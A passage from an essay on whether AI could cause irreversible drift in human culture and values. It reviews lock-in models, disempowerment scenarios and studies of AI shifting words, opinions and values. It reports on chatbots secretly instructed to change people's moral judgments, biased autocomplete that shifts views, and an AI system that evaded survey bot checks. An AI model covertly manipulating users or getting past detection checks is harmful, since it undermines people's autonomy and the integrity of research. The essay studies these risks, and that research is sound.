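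Digital archives hold far more of today's culture than anyone wrote down about Tasmania's. These texts would make a reversal possible, but people would also have to want one, as some people badly wanted to revive Hebrew as a spoken language. If future readers saw no reason to open the texts, having them would not make a reversal more likely.

### The lock-in hypothesis

People might stop wanting alternatives because they and their AI systems keep confirming each other's beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this mathematically. In the model, a group of people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements and also considers the AI's estimate, which is based on everyone's current beliefs. People treat that estimate as independent evidence, although it partly reflects their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence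 twice. The AI then learns from their updated beliefs.

The outcome depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means treating it as equal to one's own. With N − 1 people and one AI, the group is certain to settle on a false answer if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, so old evidence gains 21 per cent in weight every time it goes around the loop, even though nobody has learned anything. After 50 trips it counts for about 14,000 times as much as it should, and chance errors in the first few measurements outweigh everything people observe later. With both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81, so old evidence fades and the group finds the truth.

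Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but in their model it lasts only as long as the trust does. If people cut both weights from 0.11 to 0.09 after those 50 trips, the excess would be gone in about 45 more trips, and their own measurements would correct them. That recovery requires people to keep measuring for themselves, as everyone in the model does. People who defer to AI may stop measuring, and on questions of value it isn't clear what a measurement would be.

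They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an authority that summarised everyone's views and sent the summary back. On each of four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions moved close to one end of the scale. But the players had instructions about how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence. They were all the same model, so they may have been converging on that model's preferences, as in the chains of retelling.

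The real-world data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year, on a website other than ChatGPT's own. The researchers extracted the concepts users mentioned, selected those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. If models and users reinforce each other, variety should fall over time, and fall faster after each switch to a model trained on newer human data.

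The variety of value-related concepts fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three model switches in the data, though other measures gave unclear or opposite results for one of them. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for differences between them, all six measures pointed toward less variety after a switch, but only two of these effects were statistically significant.

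Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might be better at some tasks and attract more of them. What people type into a chatbot is also weak evidence of what they believe, since someone who asks for help with an essay on abortion may not care about the subject. Even a clear fall in variety over one year would be almost no evidence of whether it could be reversed. For now, the model is more useful than the data because it shows what would have to change.

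### Preserving values exactly

Human traditions change even when people try to keep them fixed. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that an institution run by AI systems as capable as people could keep detailed values unchanged and pursue them for millions of years, perhaps much longer.

The first part of the argument concerns storage. Suppose one detail of a tradition has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted in each generation. After 100 generations, a single copy has only a 37 per cent chance of never having changed. If there are three copies, and in each generation someone corrects any that disagrees with the other two, the detail has about a 97 per cent chance of surviving. With five copies, the chance is 99.9 per cent. Computers can make such corrections easily and much more often than once a generation.

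Scribes have also copied sacred texts very accurately, but the meaning still changed because each generation interpreted the words for itself. The rabbis who overruled a voice from heaven did so by interpreting a verse. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that an institution could preserve the interpreter as well, by keeping exact copies of the AI systems that understood the original aims and restarting one whenever a hard case came up. Such systems wouldn't grow old or hand over to successors with other ideas.

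The argument is convincing about what would be technically possible if AI becomes that capable and developers can give it stable values. But the institution would also need enough power to defend itself, and the authors imagine most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set it up. Cultural drift alone would not produce such an institution. Companies currently do almost the opposite, replacing their models every few months. The danger is that drift could affect which values people choose to preserve when they set one up, and that nobody could then correct the choice.

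AI could also help people reverse the change. A library of old models would let someone in 2100 question a system trained on the writing of 2020, which would be easier than reading the archives. Developers can also retrain current models. Kulveit and colleagues note that companies now usually adjust their chatbots to stop characters like Sydney from emerging. Retraining makes AI systems the easiest carriers of culture to change, as long as whoever controls them wants to.

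### Losing the power to change course

Kulveit and colleagues describe several ways that people who still want their old culture could lack the means to restore it. If workers expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to learn it, and companies have less reason to train them, so the number of skilled people can start falling before the AI system works well. Avoiding AI systems also becomes harder as more of public life passes through them, much as people today can hardly deal with a court without a lawyer.

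A government could in principle pay to reverse the change, but people would then depend on a state that, like oil states, might no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because protecting people from one system leaves them more exposed to another.

Protest is the last resort, and it has often worked because human soldiers and police hesitated to use force. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. An automated force might not hesitate, and a government with good enough surveillance could stop a protest before it began.

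Of the four mechanisms, this one could most plausibly make a cultural change permanent. People could reverse the effects of lost skills, mutual reinforcement and changed tastes if they still had the power to do so. The cultural argument therefore depends on the economic and political arguments to show that the change would be irreversible, even if culture could go wrong without economic or political disempowerment.

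### Conflict, reactance and the backlash of 2025 and 2026

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that scenarios like this one leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens people, because they include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. Workers organise, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812. People also want a freedom more when someone seems to be taking it away, which psychologists call reactance. If enough people expect AI to take control, their reaction could change the course of AI before that happens. Jedlička calls this possibility a social singularity.

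The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider whether states, markets and culture might keep one another in check and explain why they doubt it. But they say much less about unions, movements and conflict, and Jedlička is right that a prediction of permanent loss has to account for these.

Recent events partly support Jedlička. Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which studios can't make them use AI. Video game performers ended an almost year-long strike in July 2025 after winning rules on digital copies of their voices and bodies. That autumn, people in New York wrote messages about making real friends on subway ads for Friend, an AI companion worn as a pendant. In October 2025 Character.AI, which families had sued over teenagers' deaths, said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.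 He also mentions hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI by poisoning its training data.

Some of this works against the mechanisms above. The writers' contract, for example, helps maintain the number of people who learn to write scripts. But people were mostly reacting to harms they could see, such as lost work or a child's death. Reactance requires a threat that people notice, and according to premise 5 they won't notice a slow change in their own values. Meanwhile, more people were using chatbots, and one of the most effective campaigns of 2025 brought GPT-4o back. Jedlička expects a bloc of "AI-loyalists" to form against the resisters, and he accepts that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

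He also points out that Europe, China and the United States regulate AI differently, so a single worldwide outcome is unlikely. This may be his best argument against premise 6. If even one large society kept training its own writers, teachers and priests, others could learn from it later, as Tasmanians could have learned from the mainland if the sea had not separated them. This safeguard would be weaker if every society used the same few models.

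But conflict doesn't guarantee a good result. Jedlička writes that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power and settle a society's path permanently, and he accepts that people could still lose control of AI for good. His criticism suggests that the future is less predictable, which weakens confident claims that the loss will be permanent.

### What a reversal would require

The four mechanisms call for different remedies, and these would take very different amounts of time.

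| What stands in the way | What people would need | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people have a skill | Good records, enough learners at once and a reason to learn | About a generation, as with Hebrew |
| Models and users confirm each other's beliefs | Less trust in the models, and views that people formed without them | Months to retrain a model, longer for its users |
| AI preserves a set of values exactly | Power over the institution, or an end date that its founders built in | Perhaps never without one of these |
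| People depend on AI for income, services and security | Trained staff who could take over, and officials and soldiers able to refuse orders | Years, if those in power allow it |

Several of the skills and powers people would need to reverse the change are much easier to keep than to rebuild. A country could pay a few thousand people to go on practising a difficult art, or require its hospitals to work without AI for one day a month. It could let laws that give powers to AI systems expire unless parliament renews them. But if people no longer wanted alternatives to AI, they might see little point in these measures, and later generations would have fewer ways to reverse the change if they wanted to.

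## Detecting value change and tracing it to AI

People can't decide whether to reverse a drift in their norms and values unless they know it is happening. They would have to detect the change, then show that exposure to AI caused it and how much of it (attribution). Words are the easiest part of culture to measure, opinions are harder, and the values behind opinions are harder still, and the evidence gets weaker in the same order.

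### Vocabulary in scientific papers

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, scientists began using words such as "delve" far more often. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2024) studied such words. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) then used a list of 379 of them to estimate how many authors had AI help.

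Holzwarth and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million open-access papers. For each word, they extended the trend from 2018 to 2022 to predict how often it would have been used without AI. In December 2025, 50 per cent of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with a predicted 33 per cent. If AI added "these" to every abstract it worked on that lacked the word, it would have to have worked on a quarter of such abstracts to produce that rise (17 / 67). The true share must be higher, because AI doesn't always add the word. By combining many words, they found signs of AI help in 68 per cent of abstracts and 89 per cent of full papers.

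These figures include any paper in which AI changed some of the wording, so they don't mean that AI wrote 89 per cent of biomedical science. In passages of equal length, AI use was about twice as common in the discussion section, where scientists interpret their results, as in the methods section (68 per cent compared with 32).

Written vocabulary is poor evidence that people themselves have changed. A researcher who has a chatbot polish her English may never say "delve" herself. Measuring change through vocabulary also depends on knowing how people would write without AI, which gets harder every year. Some people pick up AI-favoured words and others avoid them, and Holzwarth and colleagues say it is unclear which effect is stronger.

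### Vocabulary in speech

Speech is better evidence than writing, because a chatbot can't edit what someone says aloud. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* that words typical of language models had become more common in talks at machine-learning conferences, as well as in abstracts. But many speakers read from prepared notes, which AI may have helped to write.

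Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. The latest version of their paper covers 824,634 episodes of mostly unscripted conversation, some from as recently as April 2026. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they combined the usage rates of other words that it doesn't favour, choosing a combination that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. This method, called synthetic control, estimates how often people would have said a favoured word such as "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared.

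Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44 per cent more science and technology episodes than the estimate. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. The researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on various earlier dates, and found almost no change.

"Delve" later fell to 15 per cent below the estimate in these podcasts. By then the public had learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, which counts slightly against premise 5, that people fail to notice or correct the drift. But newer models also used the word less, so public recognition may not fully explain the fall. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than before.

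Yakura and colleagues then tested whether talking to a chatbot can change someone's vocabulary. In a picture-guessing game with 496 people, the chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 people had noticed the pattern. People copy one another's words to a similar degree, but hundreds of millions of people have only recently begun talking to the same few chatbots.

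The spread of "delve" is harmless, but the podcast study matters because it shows that researchers can sometimes trace a cultural change to AI. They could do so because ChatGPT used the word unusually often, was released on a known date, and left other words unaffected for comparison. Changes in values would be harder to trace this way because it is much less clear which values chatbots promote and which they don't affect.

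### Opinions

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) found in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* that a biased writing assistant shifted people's opinions of social media. Some of the same researchers later ran two more experiments, with 2,582 participants in all, and found that people's opinions moved towards the assistant's side on other issues too (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*).

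In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), people wrote about standardised testing in education. As some of them typed, an AI assistant suggested phrases in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. Others read the assistant's arguments as a list before they started, and a control group had no help. On a five-point scale, those who received suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than the control group. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

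For the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks in advance on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking, and they again found a shift. They warned some participants, either before or after the task, that the assistant was biased, but the warnings didn't reduce the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

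Even the roughly 30 per cent of participants who accepted no suggestions in the first experiment shifted their opinions. This result is less reliable than the main one because these people chose to ignore the suggestions and may already have differed from the others. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that the shift could happen because people who write with AI spend less of their time coming up with ideas and more of it judging the ideas on the screen. Mor Naaman, who worked on both the 2023 and the 2026 experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he asks AI for help.

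In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately biased the assistant and measured opinions soon afterwards. They showed that a writing assistant can shift opinions, but not that the assistants people use every day do, or that the shift lasts. In the persuasion experiments with chatbots, most of the effect disappeared within months.

### Values

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer-lasting effect. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. They then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to change their minds. It argued for leniency on acts the person had rated above 5 and for strictness on those rated below 5. The average rating of the acts it defended fell from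 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later.

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway. Someone who judges an act unusually harshly one day will probably judge it a little more mildly the next time, an effect called regression to the mean. The comparison cases included both high and low ratings, so movements in opposite directions would cancel out and hide this effect. Teng and colleagues say that further analysis ruled out this explanation, but the study was small. Despite its title, it also measured verdicts on particular acts, not general values. Participants' views on how severely to punish the offenders changed much less consistently.

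Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values more directly, using a standard psychological questionnaire. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some participants first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read a fixed AI-written text about it. The chatbots had instructions not to recommend a decision or promote any values.

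People who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal values, especially success and influence, relative to values that concern other people. The shift was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average). The difference had almost vanished by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. Rahman and colleagues didn't test a conversation with another person, so talking a problem over with a friend might have the same effect.

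No study seems to have traced a change in a whole population's values to AI yet. Qiu and colleagues came closest by analyzing WildChat conversations, but they measured which concepts people typed into a chatbot. The European Social Survey has included a short set of questions about values every two years since 2002. It could show whether Europeans' values changed after 2022, but not why.

| | In experiments | Across a population |
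|---|---|---|
| Words | People still use a chatbot's words a few minutes later | Words that ChatGPT favours became more common in podcasts |
| Opinions | Biased suggestions shift opinions, at least briefly | No change traced to AI |
| Values | A conversation shifts priorities, but not for long | No change traced to AI |

Outside the laboratory, there is evidence that AI changes the words people use, but not that it changes their values. This could be because AI has no effect on values, or because researchers have no good way to measure one.

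### Why attribution is difficult

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can understate its effect on values, because AI now influences almost everyone. Someone who never uses a chatbot still reads websites that AI helped to write and talks to people who do use one. Suppose AI moves users 10 points on some scale of values, and moves non-users 6 points through what they read and hear. Comparing the two groups would show a difference of 4 points, less than half of the effect on users.

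People also choose whether to use AI and what to use it for. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage may be about to change in many ways, whatever the chatbot replies.

ChatGPT also arrived in 2022, when countries were coming out of a pandemic, Russia invaded Ukraine and prices rose quickly. Tomašev and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who grow up with scarcity care more about security and conformity. A generation that was young during those years might therefore have unusual values for reasons unrelated to AI.

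It is also hard to tell who influenced whom, because chatbots tend to express values similar to their users'. If someone and their assistant agree more after a year, either may have changed. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, people also use an assistant more when it matches their values well, so heavy users would resemble their assistants even if the assistants had no influence. Assistants can also keep people's values from changing, as they do in this model, and a study that looks only for change would miss this effect.

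AI can also distort the measurements. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI system that answered online surveys and passed 99.8 per cent of the standard checks for inattentive or automated respondents. Studying people's posts instead doesn't avoid the problem. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that AI editing changes how readers perceive a writer's views.

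Researchers' tools can also create false trends. Yakura and colleagues noticed that "um" suddenly became more common in YouTube's transcripts from about May 2020. They concluded that YouTube had probably switched to software that transcribed every "um", so they transcribed all their recordings with one fixed model.

Guilbeault and colleagues go further and propose an "uncertainty principle" for AI and culture. They argue that as models get better at describing a culture, they get worse at predicting where it will go, because the same technology is now changing it. The comparison with quantum physics is loose, since no law of nature prevents researchers from keeping an old model unchanged and using it only to measure culture. But their argument is a good reason not to use the latest AI to judge whether AI has changed people's values.

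### How many people a study would need

A slow drift could be very small in any one year. Suppose researchers want to detect a shift of 0.05 standard deviations by comparing people who had some exposure to AI with people who didn't. They accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, which gives the 1.96 below, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift (80 per cent power), which gives the 0.84:

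People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,270

They would therefore need about 12,540 people in total. Rahman and colleagues had about 50 in each group. A simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift only if it is at least 0.56 standard deviations, about 11 times as large as the shift that 12,540 people would be needed to detect.

If researchers also measure everyone's values beforehand, and those scores correlate at 0.8 with the later ones, they need only about 2,260 people per group. But if half of the people in the AI group never use the AI, the average shift falls to 0.025, and a comparison that doesn't use the earlier scores needs about 25,000 per group.

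A shift of 0.05 standard deviations can change many people's positions in a large population, even though it would move someone from the exact middle only to the 52nd percentile. If the roughly 7 million people who voted in Pennsylvania in 2024 were evenly split on an issue and their views followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would move about 140,000 of them to the other side. Naaman told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people there could decide an election. If the same shift happened every year for 20 years, a person in the middle would end up at the 84th percentile of the original population.

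Increasing a survey's sample size doesn't remove bias. If chatbots wrote 10 per cent of the answers, and their average answer was half a standard deviation from people's, the survey would show a shift of 0.05 standard deviations even if nobody's values had changed.

### Comparing possible studies

| Design | What researchers would compare | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long randomised exposure | People assigned to different assistants for a year or more | Chance decides who gets which assistant | People drop out or use other AI |
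| Staggered rollout | Places that get an AI service earlier or later | It includes influence that spreads from person to person | The places may already have been changing differently |
| Italy's 2023 ban | Italians and their neighbours | Users didn't choose when it happened | It was short and easy to get around |
| Abrupt model update | Users before and after the update, and users of other models | What the AI says changes more than who uses it | One update changes many things, and some users leave |

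Researchers have started to run longer randomised studies. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT in different ways for four weeks, but they measured loneliness and dependence, not values. A longer version could give every participant an assistant and vary one of the assistant's tendencies, such as how often it mentions a user's obligations to others. Researchers then wouldn't need to find people who don't use AI. The study would still miss most effects on norms, because those depend on what participants' friends and colleagues do.

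A staggered rollout can capture those effects if whole towns or schools get a service at different times. Jensen and Oster used this approach to study cable television in Indian villages. The approach is harder to use for chatbots because they became available across most of the world at about the same time, but schools and employers still introduce them on different dates.

Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023 was a natural experiment, but a poor one for detecting value change. The country's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT on 31 March, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people looked for ways around the block. A month without ChatGPT can disrupt someone's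 work, but it is unlikely to change their values. If 5 per cent of Italians had used it and the block had shifted their values by 0.1 standard deviations, the national average would have moved by 0.005 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 627,000 people in Italy and as many in a comparison country.

Model updates happen often and affect far more people, but their effects can be hard to interpret. Use of "delve" fell around the time a new free model came out, but public awareness of the word was also growing. Companies could solve much of this problem because they already test new versions on a random share of their users. A company with 100 million users could keep 1 per cent of them on the old version for a year and then survey both groups. Fewer than one in 100 of that million would need to respond to provide 6,270 answers, though people who answer surveys may not be typical.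 Outside researchers would need access to the data, since a company has little reason to publish evidence that its product changes people's values.

### Sahoo's Cultural Human Influence Index

Sahoo would monitor human influence over culture itself and not wait for proof that values had changed. The proposed Cultural Human Influence Index combines four scores, each between 0 and 1:

Index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

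- **Production** is the share of people's attention that goes to culture made mainly by humans.
- **Selection** is the share of decisions about what to show people that have meaningful human oversight, counting channels with a larger audience more heavily.
- **Participation** is the time people spend socially with other people, as a share of their social time with people and AI together.
- **Diversity** is how varied AI-made culture is compared with human-made culture, with a maximum of 1.

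Citizens' assemblies would set the weights, w₁ to w₄, which add up to 1. With equal weights, a country that scores 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 gets an index of 0.7. So does a country that scores 0.7 on everything, even though people in the first country have lost control of most decisions about what others see. Multiplying the four scores and taking the fourth root would reveal some of the difference, giving 0.6 for the first country and 0.7 for the second. Publishing the four scores separately would be simpler.

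Sahoo partly deals with this by requiring a review whenever any score falls by more than a set amount within 12 months. But if that amount were 5 percentage points, the selection score could fall by 4 points a year, from 0.8 to 0.2 in 15 years, without setting off a review. The assemblies would also need to set minimum levels.

Some of the scores could be misleading even on their own. Human oversight counts as meaningful only if people overrule the system often enough, so staff could raise the score by overruling good recommendations. The diversity score could rise because human culture became less varied. If AI-made culture were half as varied as human culture, the score would be 0.5, but if human culture then lost half its variety, the score would rise to 1. Sahoo accepts that the human baseline might need adjusting for this reason. A fixed baseline from before 2022 would prevent this false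 improvement, but it would become less relevant as culture changed for other reasons.

The index also measures who makes and selects culture, but doesn't directly measure what people value. People's values could change a great deal while all four scores stayed the same, if the AI systems they already used began to promote something different. The index could therefore miss a harmful drift, although Sahoo argues that none could spread unnoticed for longer than the review period if the measurements were accurate. The index would be more useful alongside regular surveys of values in many countries. Researchers could then check whether values changed most where human influence had fallen fastest, although they would still have to rule out other differences between those countries as the cause.
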